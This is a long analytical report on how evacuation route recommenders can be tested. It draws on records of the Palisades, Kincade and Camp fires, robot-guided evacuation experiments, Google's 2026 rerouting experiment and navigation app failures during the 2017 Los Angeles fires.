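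The evacuation continued into the night. At about 6:10 p.m., the fire was spreading towards neighbourhoods further along Sunset, where many residents were still at home. Officers drove through with loudspeakers and directed people down Chautauqua Boulevard to the coast highway. Homes there were catching fire by 7:15. The fire killed 12 people, five of them within the city, but nearly all residents of Pacific Palisades got out.

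The records give different times for events that matter in a test. The police log has the first radio call about a brush fire at 10:23 a.m., six minutes before the fire department's first emergency call. INRIX places the order to flee on foot after 3:15 p.m., when speed data for the western part of Sunset stopped. The police report and the scanner recordings put it at 1:05 to 1:09 p.m., and they are more reliable for this event because they come from the radio traffic. A developer who relied on the speed data alone would place the worst moment of the evacuation two hours too late.

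Emergency calls are a poor guide to who needed help. The police received more than 160 requests for assistance with evacuation, but many were about people who had already left and whose relatives couldn't reach them because the phone networks were down or overloaded. The Facebook data come in eight-hour slices, which are too coarse to follow the crisis because the first emergency call, the traffic jam, the evacuation order and the abandoned cars all fall between 8 a.m. and 4 p.m. on the same day.

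### Could other routes have helped?

Route choice seems to have made the jam on Sunset worse. If drivers had divided among the roads in their usual proportions, Sunset would have carried 59% more traffic than normal instead of 159% more. On these figures, a system that spread the cars out might have eased the jam considerably.

But the usual proportions include trips to the west, where fire blocked the coast highway. By 1 p.m. all the measured trips were heading east, and the alternatives were slow too. Traffic on Temescal Canyon Road, which runs from Sunset down to the coast highway, had fallen to 18 km an hour by noon. At 1 p.m. traffic was moving at 19 km an hour on the coast highway and 11 on the roads from there into Santa Monica, so an app could not have found a free-flowing road among these alternatives.

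Any large gain from routing had to come earlier, between about 11:15, when Sunset had already slowed, and 1 p.m., and would have depended on how much room the coast highway had then. According to Boone and colleagues, one resident who left when the order came reached a recreation centre quickly by back roads, so at least some routes were still moving just after noon. We can't tell from his trip how many more cars those roads could have taken. Archived speeds for the coast highway would show when it began to slow, which could narrow down how much room it had.

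Once fire had cut the emergency road, every route out of the Highlands used Palisades Drive. Advice could have affected only which way people turned at the bottom, and therefore how fast the queue behind them moved.

An earlier order would have helped, though probably less than the timeline suggests. The order came 81 minutes after the helicopter coordinator's prediction, but traffic on Sunset was already slowing within half an hour of the prediction. An order at 10:46, when the prediction was made, could have put evacuees on the road up to half an hour earlier, while it still had room. At 900 cars per lane per hour, that is at most about 450 cars per lane, minus ordinary traffic. An extra outbound lane, open from 11:15 until the cars burned at about 1 p.m., could have carried around 1,600. The slow roads into Santa Monica would have limited that gain, and a reversed lane would have been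 in the way of fire engines.

It would probably have helped most if people had left before the fire started. Forecasters had warned of extreme fire danger for days, and the city had sent a warning to over 140,000 people the day before. Gregory Jordan, who worked on the University of Maryland analysis, described residents as caught between the flames and the sea, without "enough ways out". The records support that judgement for the afternoon, but they don't show whether better routing could have saved time in the late morning.

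### Advice that nobody received

The value of a recommendation is the difference between two clearance times:

$$\text{effect} = T(\text{new advice}) - T(\text{advice people had})$$

A record contains only $T(\text{advice people had})$. The other term is what would have happened if evacuees had received different advice, and no amount of data from the same evacuation can measure it.

Comparing drivers who took different roads on the same day can't by itself show which road a system should recommend. People who took a quiet road may have left earlier, lived closer to it or known the area better. The road may also have been fast only because few people used it, in which case it would slow down if a system sent everyone there.

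The town of 100 cars shows how this can mislead. Suppose a record shows that 80 cars left by road A and 20 by road B, with the last car arriving at step 9. No more than five cars entered road B in any step, and none had to queue. A system recommends the 60–40 split, which should get everyone out by step 7 if road B admits ten cars a step. If it admits only five, the 40 cars need eight steps to enter and the last arrives at step 11, two steps later than without the advice. Both capacities fit the record, because a count shows a road's capacity only when the road is full. The record therefore doesn't reveal the capacity of an alternative that few drivers used.

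Often nobody knows what advice people received, either. The police teams that managed the first night of the Palisades Fire left only a basic form, with no record of their objectives or where they had sent officers. Residents later told officials that they had not known of any central, accurate source for the latest evacuation routes. Navigation apps presumably gave many of them directions, but anyone testing a route recommendation would need the companies' logs to find out what those directions were.

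Even a complete log may reveal little about compliance. Guo and colleagues point out that a driver's behaviour can show whether the advice had any effect only when the recommended route differs from the one the driver would have chosen anyway.

### Replay tests

A replay test runs a system on the recorded data of a past emergency, using only what was known at each moment. For the Palisades Fire, a tester would:

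1. Stamp each input with the time at which it became available, which may be later than the time it describes. A fire map for 11:00 that reached dispatchers at 11:40 enters the test at 11:40.
2. Run the system minute by minute and store its advice for each neighbourhood.
3. Compare each recommended route with the roads that fire closed and the times at which they closed.

This test could show whether the system would have sent anyone from the Highlands onto the emergency road after flames had reached it, and whether it would have advised leaving before 12:07. Passing would be good evidence that a system can handle late and conflicting information, which planners' simulations often leave out. The test must also exclude hindsight. A model trained on news coverage of the fire may already have learned that Sunset jammed, so the developer would have to use one whose training data end before the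 fire.

Traffic forecasts are much easier to test against records than route recommendations. A forecast that nobody saw couldn't have changed the traffic, so Rafi and Hasan could compare theirs directly with detector measurements from 37 hours of the Los Angeles fires. They had data only from freeway detectors, so the test did not include Sunset Boulevard.

A route recommendation would have changed the traffic. If a replay sends one car down the coast highway at 11:30, the recorded speed gives a fair estimate of its trip, but that speed is wrong for 3,000 cars because they weren't on the highway when it was recorded. A replay can therefore assess road safety for everyone who follows the recommendation, but travel times for only the first few.

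### Testing a simulator on a second event

A simulator that predicts real evacuations well can estimate how the extra cars would affect traffic. The fairest way to check its predictions is to set its parameters from one event and then predict another without changing them. This requires data from both events on the number of cars, their departure times and routes, the road closures and any traffic control.

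Detectors on the same highway recorded traffic during the Kincade and Glass fires, a year apart, which allows a partial test of whether one evacuation can predict another. A model that took its slowdown from the Kincade Fire would have predicted two to three times the slowdown that Rohaert and colleagues measured in the Glass Fire, and about half the slowdown measured in the Silverado Fire. This is discouraging, because driving speed is one of the easier things to measure, and the differences between evacuations seem to be as large as the slowdown itself.

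Zhao and Wong used survey answers from 466 people who had been through three Californian wildfire disasters to make their simulator more realistic. They then simulated a hypothetical fire in Berkeley. The survey answers make the inputs more credible, but there is no real outcome to check the results against.

Reconstructions of past fires can fill gaps in the records with assumptions. Lu and colleagues took the road closures in their Lahaina model from an official timeline, but they had to assume how many cars were waiting on the side streets. In the model, reversing one lane let out 685 more cars when traffic was heavy but only about 140 more when it was lighter. Their claim that one extra lane is enough holds in both cases, but the number of people it would have helped depends on how many cars were waiting, which nobody counted.

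Much better records of the Paradise evacuation now exist than the newspaper reports Google's researchers used. NIST's account of the Camp Fire includes maps of how traffic jams progressed, statistics on phone alerts, detector data from a nearby highway and an analysis of abandoned vehicles. A team could set up a model using data from another fire and then try to predict the traffic jams on those maps.

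A simulator that predicts ordinary queues correctly may still be wrong about contraflow if neither event used it, so the second event should include the kind of traffic control that the recommender would propose.

### Natural experiments

Sometimes chance gives similar people different advice. A phone alert may reach one side of a street and not the other, or a message sign may fail on one of two parallel roads. Researchers could then measure the effect of the advice without a simulator by comparing the two groups, if the groups were alike beforehand and someone recorded their routes and the advice they received. The groups must also use different roads, because if they share a bottleneck, advice that helps one group may delay the other.

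The Palisades and Eaton fires started on the same day, but comparing them fails most of these conditions. The Maryland analysis found that evacuees moved much more easily through Altadena's grid of streets than through Pacific Palisades. Yet the Eaton Fire, which burned Altadena, killed 19 people, while the Palisades Fire killed 12. An obvious explanation is that many orders in Altadena came late at night, whereas residents of Pacific Palisades could see the fire in daylight. The comparison shows that a town with a better road network can still have more deaths, but it can't measure the effect of either the roads or the timing because the populations and the fires also differed.

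An app could produce clearer evidence than evacuation records by randomly assigning drivers to two routes that seemed equally safe and fast, then comparing the results. This would be hard to defend once a fire made one route look more dangerous, but it could measure how drivers respond to advice in the early hours of a hurricane evacuation, when there is time to correct a mistake.

### Recommenders and real evacuations

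No published test seems to score a route recommender against a real evacuation. Guo and colleagues built a system that allows for drivers who ignore advice, and Borgwardt and colleagues placed a model fire where the Camp Fire had burned, but both groups tested only in simulation. A company or an emergency agency may have run such a test without publishing it.

The Kincade dataset would allow a modest first test. A developer could give a recommender the fire maps, orders and closures as they became known, then compare the highway it chose with the trips that Xu and colleagues recorded. If most drivers had already taken that highway, following the advice would have changed little. If few had, the advice would have differed from what most drivers did, but the dataset would not show whether the highway had room for everyone else.

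## Do people follow the recommended route, and what happens when many do?

A recommended route can fail if too few or too many people take it. In wildfires, most drivers seem to ignore navigation apps and take roads they know. In experiments inside buildings, people have followed a robot guide minutes after watching it get lost. Planners have to allow for both, since a plan designed for half the drivers to comply may work badly if only a tenth or nearly all of them do.

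### Drivers who choose their own road

Many evacuation plans assume that people take the shortest route to their nearest exit. *Wayfinding during a wildfire evacuation* (Brachman, Church and colleagues, 2020) tested this after one fire with an online survey in which evacuees marked their routes on a map. Only 31% had taken the shortest route to their nearest exit. The routes people chose were significantly longer than the shortest routes in distance and travel time. The downhill slope of the roads and the elevation of the exits may have influenced their choices.

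The study compared people's routes with the shortest path, not with any instruction they had received, so the 31% isn't a compliance rate. Some people may have avoided the nearest exit because they saw smoke in that direction. Still, a simulator that assumed everyone took the shortest route would have been wrong about roughly two-thirds of these evacuees. The survey covers a single fire and relies on people's memory of a frightening drive, and Brachman and colleagues call it a snapshot.

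Surveys that asked about navigation apps found that few evacuees used them. *Developing Transportation Response Strategies for Wildfire Evacuations* (Zhao and Wong, 2021) found that 8% to 19% of surveyed Californian evacuees followed GPS directions, depending on the fire, although 78% to 87% had navigation in their car or on their phone. Zhao and Wong suggest that people knew the roads or weren't going far, as about two-thirds stayed within their county. The respondents were volunteers who were wealthier and owned more vehicles than average. One of the three disasters in the survey had only 37 respondents.

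In a larger survey of more than 700 people in California, Oregon and Colorado, many also said they would follow familiar routes instead of GPS in a wildfire, according to Washington State University's *Researchers work to improve wildfire evacuation planning*. These are intentions, and people may act differently in a real fire. Route advice is most useful when fallen trees or landslides block the familiar road, and Ji Yun Lee, one of the researchers, warns that relying on familiar routes can delay people in that case.

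Most people surveyed after the 2024 Roxborough Park drill said they had followed the instruction to leave by the northern routes. Of the 108 who completed the survey, 78 said so, or 72% if all of them answered this question. Participants also said they had chosen the shortest route (22 answers), a familiar one (12) or something else (10). The answers total 122, so some people gave more than one.

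The observers' records roughly agree. Most of the 125 cars they tracked took the designated routes, and a fairly small share left by the main road that residents use every day. Some people in the northern part of the community first drove south, towards the imaginary fire. Dugstad and colleagues see this as possible evidence of "movement to the familiar", in which people in burning buildings tend to leave by a way they already know.

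The observers saw each car at only a few points and inferred the most probable route between them. They did not record 48 of the cars at the end of the drill. Drill volunteers aren't typical residents, so the 72% is likely to be near the upper end for that community, unless police at the junctions enforce the route.

Leaving when ordered and taking the recommended road are separate decisions. Zhao and Wong cite research that put compliance with mandatory evacuation orders at around 90%, though phone data from the Kincade Fire gave only about 46%. Neither figure measures how many people follow a recommended route, so it is a mistake for a route planner to use either one that way.

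### Following a robot that had already made mistakes

Most experiments on overtrust, which means following a guide more than its reliability justifies, use robots in buildings. In an early one, Robinette and Howard's *Trust in Emergency Evacuation Robots*, 15 volunteers went through simulated emergencies in a three-dimensional virtual building. Only a third followed the robot in every scenario, so the experiment gave little sign of overtrust.

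The result was very different in a real building. Robinette, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios*, ran their main experiment with 26 people, who didn't know its purpose. Georgia Tech Research Institute's *In Emergencies Would You Trust a Robot?* (2016) describes the procedure:

1. A robot with the words "Emergency Guide Robot" on its side led each volunteer to a conference room. A hidden researcher controlled it.
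2. For some of the volunteers, it first went into the wrong room and drove around in a circle twice.
3. While the volunteer sat in the conference room with the door closed, the researchers filled the hallway with artificial smoke, which set off an alarm.
4. When the volunteer opened the door, the robot pointed to an exit at the back of the building, away from the signposted doorway that the volunteer had come in by.

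All 26 participants followed the robot, including the half who had just seen it perform badly. In smaller follow-up tests, several people followed the robot even after an experimenter told them it had broken down. In another test, the robot pointed to a dark room with no visible exit. Most people did not leave the way they had come in, and some went towards the room even though furniture blocked it.

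About 13 people saw the robot fail and all of them then followed it, but this is a small group. If a share $p$ of such people would refuse, the chance that none of 13 refuses is $(1-p)^{13}$. This falls below 5% only when $p$ is above about 21%, so the result is compatible with as many as one in five such people refusing.

A more serious doubt is whether the volunteers believed the fire was real. The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?* lists explanations from the researchers themselves. People may have known they were in no real danger, followed the robot out of politeness, or thought they had to follow it to complete the experiment. Most were students, who may trust technology more than other people do.

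The robot also directed volunteers away from smoke in the hallway they had entered through, so someone who distrusted the robot might still have gone the same way. Avoiding smoke can't explain why people in the follow-up test hesitated to leave by the entrance when the robot pointed at a dark, blocked room, so that test is better evidence of overtrust than the main result.

Three later studies confirm that people tend to follow a robot, but they are weaker evidence that people follow one that has made mistakes, because their robots had given people little reason for doubt. In *Learning Evacuee Models from Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation Experiments* (2023), Nayyar, Paik and colleagues set off smoke alarms while 14 volunteers were reading, and 12 of them followed a remotely driven robot towards a distant exit they did not know. *Validation and Evacuee Modeling of Virtual Robot-guided Emergency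 Evacuation Experiments* repeated a similar physical experiment in virtual reality, with a plan registered in advance, and people's choice of exit, evacuation times and trust closely matched those in the real building. In *Robot guided emergency evacuation from a simulated space station* (2023), all nine participants followed a free-flying robot.

Evacuees may follow a crowd rather than a robot. In the simulation described in *Modeling Evacuee Behavior for Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation* (2023), groups ran towards one exit while the robot directed the participant to another, and most participants followed the crowd. Nayyar, Zoloty and colleagues (2020) found that people were more likely to follow a robot against the crowd if it gave an explanation, even one that contained no useful information. This casts doubt on whether explanations help evacuees judge advice. The same concern applies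 to chatbots, which can produce an explanation for any route.

### What might decide which error people make

Knowing another way out seems to protect people only partly from bad advice. Most evacuees from Californian wildfires were leaving neighbourhoods they knew, and few used GPS. The volunteers in the 2016 experiment also knew a way out, the door they had come in by, but did not use it.

The results may differ partly because the studies measured different things. The robot stood in view and pointed, whereas a driver has to decide to open an app. The wildfire surveys show that few people asked for directions, but not how many of those who asked would have followed bad ones. In the same evacuation, long-time residents could easily ignore the app while visitors and newcomers follow any route it gives.

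The Georgia Tech researchers suspect that people saw the robot as an "authority figure" and were more willing to trust it under time pressure. They contrast their result with simulation studies without a realistic emergency, where people did not trust a robot that had made mistakes. Police officers and official alerts have more authority than a robot, so people might follow a wrong evacuation order from them at least as readily, though none of these experiments tested that.

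A driver who sees smoke ahead has a reason to reject the recommended road, while one who sees smoke on the familiar road has a reason to try an unfamiliar one. In the 2016 study, the researchers could make people doubt the robot only by having it make errors during the emergency. A driver may not see that a recommendation is wrong until the flames are in sight, by which time cars behind may make it impossible to turn round.

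These explanations come from comparing experiments that differ in many ways at once, including the building, the kind of guide, how realistic the threat was and how many other people were present. They are reasonable guesses that a developer would need to test with the particular app or sign.

### How the same advice moves a jam

Suppose 30 cars a minute reach a fork where two equally long roads lead out of town, and each road can carry 15 cars a minute. If half the cars take each road, no queue forms. Now suppose every driver follows an app that recommends the road with the shorter queue, but the app's traffic data are ten minutes old.

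The app happens to send everyone down road A first. After ten minutes, 150 cars are waiting at A, road B is empty, and the queue at A is only starting to show in the data. The app then switches everyone to B. The two queues are equal at minute 15, but because the data is delayed, the app keeps sending cars to B until minute 25. By then road A has been empty for five minutes and 225 cars are waiting at B, where the last to arrive will wait 15 minutes. The jam has moved to B and grown, although the two roads together had room for every car.

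If the data were one minute old, the same sequence would leave a queue of only about 22 cars. Splitting the drivers evenly would avoid the queue no matter how old the data were. A system that many people use therefore needs either very fresh data or a rule that divides drivers among routes.

A wrong entry on a map can have the same effect as old data. *À cause d'un bug, Google Maps envoie de nombreux automobilistes* (Loupia, 2026) reports that Google Maps showed the A9, a main road in Scotland, as closed when it was open. It sent drivers onto a single-track country road, and residents of three villages in Perthshire couldn't get out of their homes.

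Crowding can also occur without an error. In the simulations in *Algorithmic navigation reduces route diversity and amplifies emissions inequality in cities*, cars concentrated on fewer roads when a high share of drivers followed a navigation service. The effect of additional followers on emissions changed at a threshold that varied by city and service. A share of guided drivers that works well in one city may therefore be too high in another.

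### Why the best plan gives some drivers a longer trip

Splitting drivers between two equally good roads puts no driver at a disadvantage, but towns seldom have two equally good roads. Suppose 1,000 drivers can take a short road, which takes 10 minutes plus one minute for every 50 cars on it, or a long one, which takes 20 minutes plus one minute for every 100 cars. If every driver looks for the fastest trip, about 667 take the short road and 333 the long one. At this split, called the user equilibrium, both trips take 23.3 minutes.

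The system optimum sends 500 cars down each road. The short road then takes 20 minutes and the long one 25, so the average falls to 22.5 minutes. Compared with the user equilibrium, drivers on the short road arrive 3 minutes 20 seconds sooner and those on the long road 1 minute 40 seconds later.

A driver who ignores the plan and switches to the short road saves almost five minutes and delays each of the 500 people already on it by only 1.2 seconds, so hardly anybody would notice the harm until many drivers did the same.

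In *Understanding congested travel in urban areas*, Çolak, Lima and González modelled a central routing scheme that gave varying weight to the good of all drivers, and found that a moderate weight was enough to save a significant amount of collective travel time. This is encouraging for evacuation planners, since the smaller detours this involves are easier to justify and probably easier to get people to accept.

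### Guided drivers in a simulated Berkeley fire

Zhao and Wong varied the share of guided drivers in a simulated evacuation of the Berkeley Hills in California. The simulated fire starts just outside the city on a weekend morning and spreads like the one that burned the nearby Oakland Hills in 1991. Fifteen minutes later, officials order 7,438 households to leave, and the households take 12,621 vehicles.

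Guided drivers receive a new fastest route every 10 seconds, calculated from traffic speeds over the previous 20 seconds. The other drivers keep to the route that would be fastest on empty roads. The table shows the largest number of vehicles inside the burning area at any one time, and how long it took for every vehicle to get at least a mile from the evacuation zone.

| Share of drivers guided by live traffic | Most vehicles in the fire area at once | Clearance time (hours) |
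|---|---|---|
| None | 943 | 3.2 |
| 15%, about the share in the surveys | 782 | 2.9 |
| 50% | 381 | 2.1 |
| 100% | 86 | 1.2 |
| 15%, signal lost after 30 minutes | 771 | 2.8 |
| 50%, signal lost after 30 minutes | 474 | 2.1 |
| 15% or 50%, signal lost after 6 minutes | 979 | 3.1 |

Most of the gain came by the time half of drivers were following the guidance. Raising the share from 15% to 50% took 401 vehicles out of the fire area, and raising it from 50% to 100% took out another 295, although that step required more additional drivers.

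Losing the signal after six minutes eliminated the benefit, because almost nobody had left home and no jams had formed for the app to route around. Losing it after half an hour did little harm when 15% of drivers were guided. When 50% were guided, the total time vehicles spent in the fire area rose from 279 vehicle-hours to 411, even though clearance time stayed the same.

The simulation doesn't show the jam moving from road to road, even when every driver is guided, but its assumptions largely rule that out. Its traffic data are at most seconds old and cover every street. The Berkeley Hills also have many small roads leading down to safety, so cars can usually be sent another way. In Google's simulation of Mill Valley, which has few alternative roads, rerouting helped much less.

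The model probably overstates the benefit of guidance. Its unguided drivers never turn off when they see a queue, whereas a real resident might know a side street. It also assumes that each lane can carry 1,900 vehicles an hour, well above the peak on Interstate 26 before Hurricane Floyd. In the model, fallen trees never block a road and there is no other traffic. The routing rule picks the fastest road and doesn't account for the fire, so the model can't show whether an app would have sent people towards the fire.

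Other measures did as well or better in the same simulation. Reversing lanes on the main routes to just beyond the evacuation zone left 367 vehicles in the fire area at the worst moment, about the same as guiding half the drivers. Limiting each household to one car left 245. Evacuating four zones half an hour apart left 49, though clearance took as long as with no guidance. All of these measures also depend on compliance. For a city with few police officers, persuading more residents to use navigation might be easier than setting up contraflow, but only if the phone network survives the early part of the fire.

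### Google's experiment in ten cities

*The power of collaboration* (Arora and Kreidieh, 2026) summarises a Google experiment on real traffic, published in *Nature Cities* in 2026. The researchers picked about 100 regularly congested stretches of road in each of ten large US cities and changed the Google Maps algorithm to prefer alternatives with similar travel times on similar types of road. The change affected fewer than 2% of observed trips.

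For six months, the algorithm alternated daily between the altered and normal versions, which researchers call a switchback design. If Google had instead rerouted a random half of drivers on the same day, the other half would also have had emptier roads, and comparing the two groups would have missed much of the benefit. Alternating days avoids this by comparing traffic across the whole city on altered and normal days. The method assumes that one day's routing has little effect on the next day's traffic, which would be wrong if drivers learned new routes and kept using them.

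Speeds on the targeted stretches rose by about 2%. Across all the affected roads, including those that received the extra cars, speeds rose by about 0.35%, and by 0.5% in the morning and afternoon rush hours. Slashdot's *Why Google Told Drivers to Drive a Longer Way On Purpose* (2026), which quotes a report by the news site SFGate, reports that travel times fell by 0.7%, or about 13 seconds on a half-hour trip. The gain was largest in cities such as Los Angeles, where the researchers targeted highways and speeds rose by about 4.6%.

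These effects are small but believable, because the experiment changed the routing and measured how actual traffic responded. It gives much stronger evidence than a simulation would that sending drivers on different routes can help the whole network. The alternative routes took the extra cars without slowing enough to cancel the benefit.

### Drivers who had not agreed to it

Unlike a simulation, the experiment affected real drivers. Smith (2026) objected to the lack of consent in *Google Maps Sent Drivers the Long Way on Purpose, Without Their Consent*, an article for the conservative site RedState. Google declined to tell SFGate whether it had informed the drivers or the city authorities.

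Google's main defence would be that the alternatives had similar travel times. Drivers could also still pick another route, as Roepel (2026) points out in *The Reason Why Google Maps Sometimes Gives You A Bad Route*. But that choice is of little use to drivers who don't know that the app has started to weigh other people's interests. Arora and Kreidieh report changes in road speeds but not how much time the rerouted drivers gained or lost, which is what those drivers would most want to know.

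The objection is mild when only seconds are at stake, since an app's maker always decides how to rank routes. It is much stronger if the longer route is also more dangerous. An evacuee who opens a navigation app probably believes it is looking for the best way out for their own car.

One argument for routing people for the common good is that they would accept it in advance. In the example with 1,000 drivers, residents who don't know which road they will get have reason to prefer the even split, because the average trip is shorter. The argument fails if the system assigns roads by address, because people at one end of town would know that they always get the long road. They might fairly ask for something in return, such as an earlier departure or a limit on the detour.

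A no-notice evacuation leaves no time for this discussion, so a town would have to hold it when it adopts its plan. Telling people that their route is longer for the sake of others might lower compliance, but keeping it secret seems worse. Drivers who have read that an app sometimes sends them the long way on purpose may distrust an unfamiliar route meant to keep them away from a fire.

### Why an ordinary commute is weak evidence

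Google's experiment worked on roads where a few cars determined whether traffic flowed or jammed. Suppose a road can take 900 cars an hour and 920 arrive. The queue grows by 20 cars an hour, and sending 2% of the drivers elsewhere almost stops that growth. During an evacuation, 1,800 cars an hour might arrive, and sending 2% elsewhere would only slow the queue's growth from 900 cars an hour to 864.

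The experiment doesn't show what happens when a system reroutes half the drivers, which would fix the problem in theory. Alexandre Bayen, a co-author of the study, told SFGate that the team had deliberately "only operated at the margin", because a large improvement would attract more drivers until the roads filled up again. That concern hardly applies to an evacuation, in which a town empties once. A bigger concern is that the alternative roads, which usually have some spare capacity on a weekday, may also be full in an evacuation. In the model of Lahaina, better routing got almost no additional people out while the exits were jammed.

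Commuters also travel in many directions, know their usual journey time and can try another road tomorrow, whereas evacuees mostly head the same way and have no second chance if the route is bad. Routing errors can also be more dangerous for evacuees. Google could treat two roads as equivalent if they took about as long, but in a wildfire one of those roads may run through burning brush.

A stadium emptying after a match would be a closer everyday comparison to an evacuation, because thousands of people leave one place within an hour and fill the roads around it. Google or a city could notify drivers, alternate between ordinary and coordinated routing over a season, and measure how long the car parks take to clear. That would test large diversions and the effect of giving many drivers the same advice on crowded roads. It wouldn't show whether frightened people take an unfamiliar road when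 their neighbours are all turning the other way.

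## What has gone wrong when guidance met a real disaster?

In December 2017, navigation apps directed drivers towards Los Angeles streets that officials were evacuating because of a fire. This is the best-documented case of route guidance failing in a disaster, though nobody seems to have traced an injury to it. Most other documented failures are either breakdowns in the alerts that tell people to leave or errors in ordinary traffic, which show how guidance can go wrong but not how much harm the same error would do in a fire.

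### The Los Angeles fires of December 2017

The Skirball Fire started at about 5 a.m. on Wednesday 6 December beside Interstate 405, which runs through the hills between the San Fernando Valley and the west side of the city. Authorities closed the northbound lanes between the 10 and 101 freeways (Gray, 2017, *California Fires*). Thousands of drivers then looked for another way through the hills, where part of Bel Air was under evacuation orders.

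If an app has no record that a street is closed, it can rank the empty street as a good way around a traffic jam. In a motion to the city council, councillor Koretz (2017) wrote that apps had recommended streets in evacuation areas "because the data indicated there was no traffic".

Drivers complained on Twitter that morning. One wrote that Waze, a navigation app that Google owns, had offered to save eight minutes with a route through the fire. Another said that Google Maps, Waze and Apple Maps all still showed the closed freeway as usable. These posts show that people saw bad directions, but they don't show how close anyone came to the flames. USA Today's *Waze sent commuters toward California wildfires, drivers say* (2017) has better evidence because the newspaper's reporter tested Waze at midmorning, several hours after the fire began, by asking for a route to the Getty Center, a museum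 beside the freeway. Waze suggested Bellagio Road, which leads into the heart of Bel Air, but a police officer was stopping drivers at the junction. The app showed neither the closure nor the fire, and it still didn't show the fire on Thursday.

Los Angeles officials gave differing accounts of the risk from navigation apps during the 2017 wildfires. The police first asked drivers to avoid the apps, according to a Los Angeles Times report that other outlets repeated. By Thursday a police spokesman was telling reporters that people could use them, but "with caution anywhere near the fires", according to CBS News' *Navigation apps could pose risk in California wildfires* (2017). KPCC's *LAPD warns navigation apps sent drivers into Skirball Fire zone* (2017) reports that officials said apps had routed some drivers into burning neighbourhoods. But a police information officer told Jalopnik that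 the department knew of no specific case in which an app had led a driver to a fire (*LA Police Ask Drivers To Avoid Using Navigation Apps*).

Roadblocks may explain the difference. Slate's *Can You Trust Navigation Apps During a Major Emergency?* (2017) reports that officials had to turn back cars that apps had sent to closed roads, so many drivers probably got no farther than a roadblock. None of these reports identifies anyone hurt because of the routing, but they all date from the first days, when an injury might not yet have been reported.

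The extra cars could also have harmed other people. According to MyNewsLA, Koretz told reporters that the cars had congested streets that officials wanted clear for residents and fire engines. Nobody seems to have measured the resulting delay.

Waze replied that the police were relying on information from Wednesday morning and that the company had worked hard that afternoon to update its maps. By Thursday it had closed about 110 road segments, only 13 of which the city's transport department had identified. The others presumably came from Waze's staff and volunteer map editors. Carrier Management put the total that day at about 150. A Waze spokeswoman said the fires were moving so fast that the company had trouble keeping up.

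Google said that it used algorithms and manual methods to record emergency closures and would keep updating its map. Apple did not immediately reply to CBS News. On Thursday, a Google web search for the fires brought up a map of where they had spread, but directions in Google Maps did not show them.

### Missing closures and late ones

KPCC's account points to two faults. Nobody had sent the apps the borders of the evacuation zone, and a road closure went through several checks, starting with officers in the field, before it reached Waze. Waze said it would normally have marked such neighbourhoods as off limits within an hour or two.

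Koretz suggested that "a simple change in the program code" could prevent a repeat, but an app can avoid evacuation zones only if someone sends it their borders. ABC7's *Los Angeles City Hall wants mobile apps to help ease traffic* reports that apps also sent drivers where they should not go during two later fires, the Getty Fire and a Palisades fire that preceded the one of January 2025.

Drivers could not easily supply the missing information either. One person who knew that the 405 had closed complained that Waze would not accept a report from someone outside the area. This rule probably keeps out mistakes and pranks on an ordinary day, but after an evacuation the people who know most about a closed street are no longer there.

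In Bel Air, the officer at the junction was the human check that worked. The Palisades jam of 2025 showed that a city can't rely on officers at junctions in a larger fire. Each check further up the chain makes a false closure less likely but a late closure more likely.

An app can avoid much of this trade-off by labelling some roads "unknown" instead of only "open" or "closed". Google announced a version of this in 2019, saying that Maps would show both confirmed closures and possible closures based on users' responses, according to Route Fifty's *Google Maps Wants to Help You Navigate During Natural Disasters* (2019).

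In the earlier example, a single report raises the chance that a road is blocked from 10% to 31%. Suppose the road is a back street that saves eight minutes if it is open and adds 30 if the driver has to turn round. Before the report, taking it saves about four minutes on average. After the report, taking it adds nearly four, so the app should stop recommending it, although it is still more likely to be open than closed. This counts only lost time. If the street may be on fire, the app should stop recommending it at a much smaller chance of a blockage.

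A system that is unsure about road conditions should still offer a route, since someone who has to leave needs the least bad road. In November 2025, a user of Apple's support forum posted that Apple Maps had refused to plan a trip from Colorado to Missouri "because of current road conditions", and wanted to know how to switch this off. It is unclear whether this was a safety feature or a fault, but the complaint shows how people may react to a refusal without an explanation. A better message would name the doubtful stretch, offer the route that avoids it and give the age of the last report.

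### What the apps do now

The companies have added hazard features since 2017. The table summarises how Google, Waze and Apple describe them.

| App | Fires and floods | Evacuation zones |
|---|---|---|
| Google Maps | Approximate fire outlines, and an alert if the chosen route enters an area affected by a fire, flood, earthquake or storm | The fire outline does not mark them |
| Waze | Road closures, shelters, and alerts that volunteers can request | Warns drivers whose destination is in a zone, and by default avoids zones that officials supplied in advance |
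| Apple Maps | Road closures | iPhone alerts, which are separate from the map app, can include a map of the affected area |

Waze steers drivers around zones it knows beforehand, even if the trip takes longer, though they can still choose the faster route. When it receives a zone during a crisis, it offers people heading there a chance to change their destination, but it may route other drivers through the zone until the map is up to date. Waze lists New York City, Florida, South Carolina, Georgia and Virginia Beach as the places where it avoids pre-supplied zones. These are all coastal places where officials can draw hurricane zones long before a storm, and the list includes no part of California.

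Another gap is that drivers see the warning only if their destination is inside the zone, not if their route merely crosses it, according to Waze's *Request for Evacuation Zones & Crisis Alerts Activation Notification*. Many drivers on 6 December 2017 were trying to get past Bel Air. If officials drew a new zone there today, those drivers might again get neither a warning nor a detour until someone closed the streets on the map.

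For the Los Angeles fires of January 2025, Waze's *Building Resilient Communities* reports closures on about 5,000 road segments, which affected 177,500 drives. This is many times the 2017 figure, though the fires were also much larger. Waze also shared 195 evacuation zones, which 17,100 drivers viewed, and sent shelter locations to 2.5 million drivers. None of these figures measures how long a closure took to appear, so they don't show whether Waze has solved the problem of 2017. Waze invites cities to include it in drills, where an emergency agency could time how long a test closure takes to reach the map.

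Smaller places may get less help. Waze considers the number of its users in the area and global media coverage, among other factors, when it decides how to respond to a crisis. If a fire threatened a town of 2,000 people at dawn, there would be few users and little coverage during the hour when road closures matter most.

Google outlines wildfires from satellite data with a resolution of about 4 to 6 km and refreshes the map at most every hour, according to its *SOS Alerts, wildfire estimated impacted areas*. The outline can be several miles off, and it may miss fires in grass and other small fuel. It can warn a driver who is about to cross a region with a large fire, but it is often too coarse to distinguish two roads out of the same town, which may be less than one satellite cell apart. The coverage list leaves out Hawaii, where the Lahaina fire happened, but the list may be out of date,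 because it includes only four countries and Matias and Brandt report 34.

Google's map shows when it was last updated and uses yellow shading for areas where an active fire is less certain. Drivers have to look for these details, though, and neither shows which road to take.

Google Maps now lets drivers report flooded roads, according to Android Central's *Google Maps adds reporting options for weather-related roadside hazards*, but a report can appear only after somebody has reached the water. Apple Maps users have been able to report road closures since iOS 26, according to MacRumors, with the same limitation.

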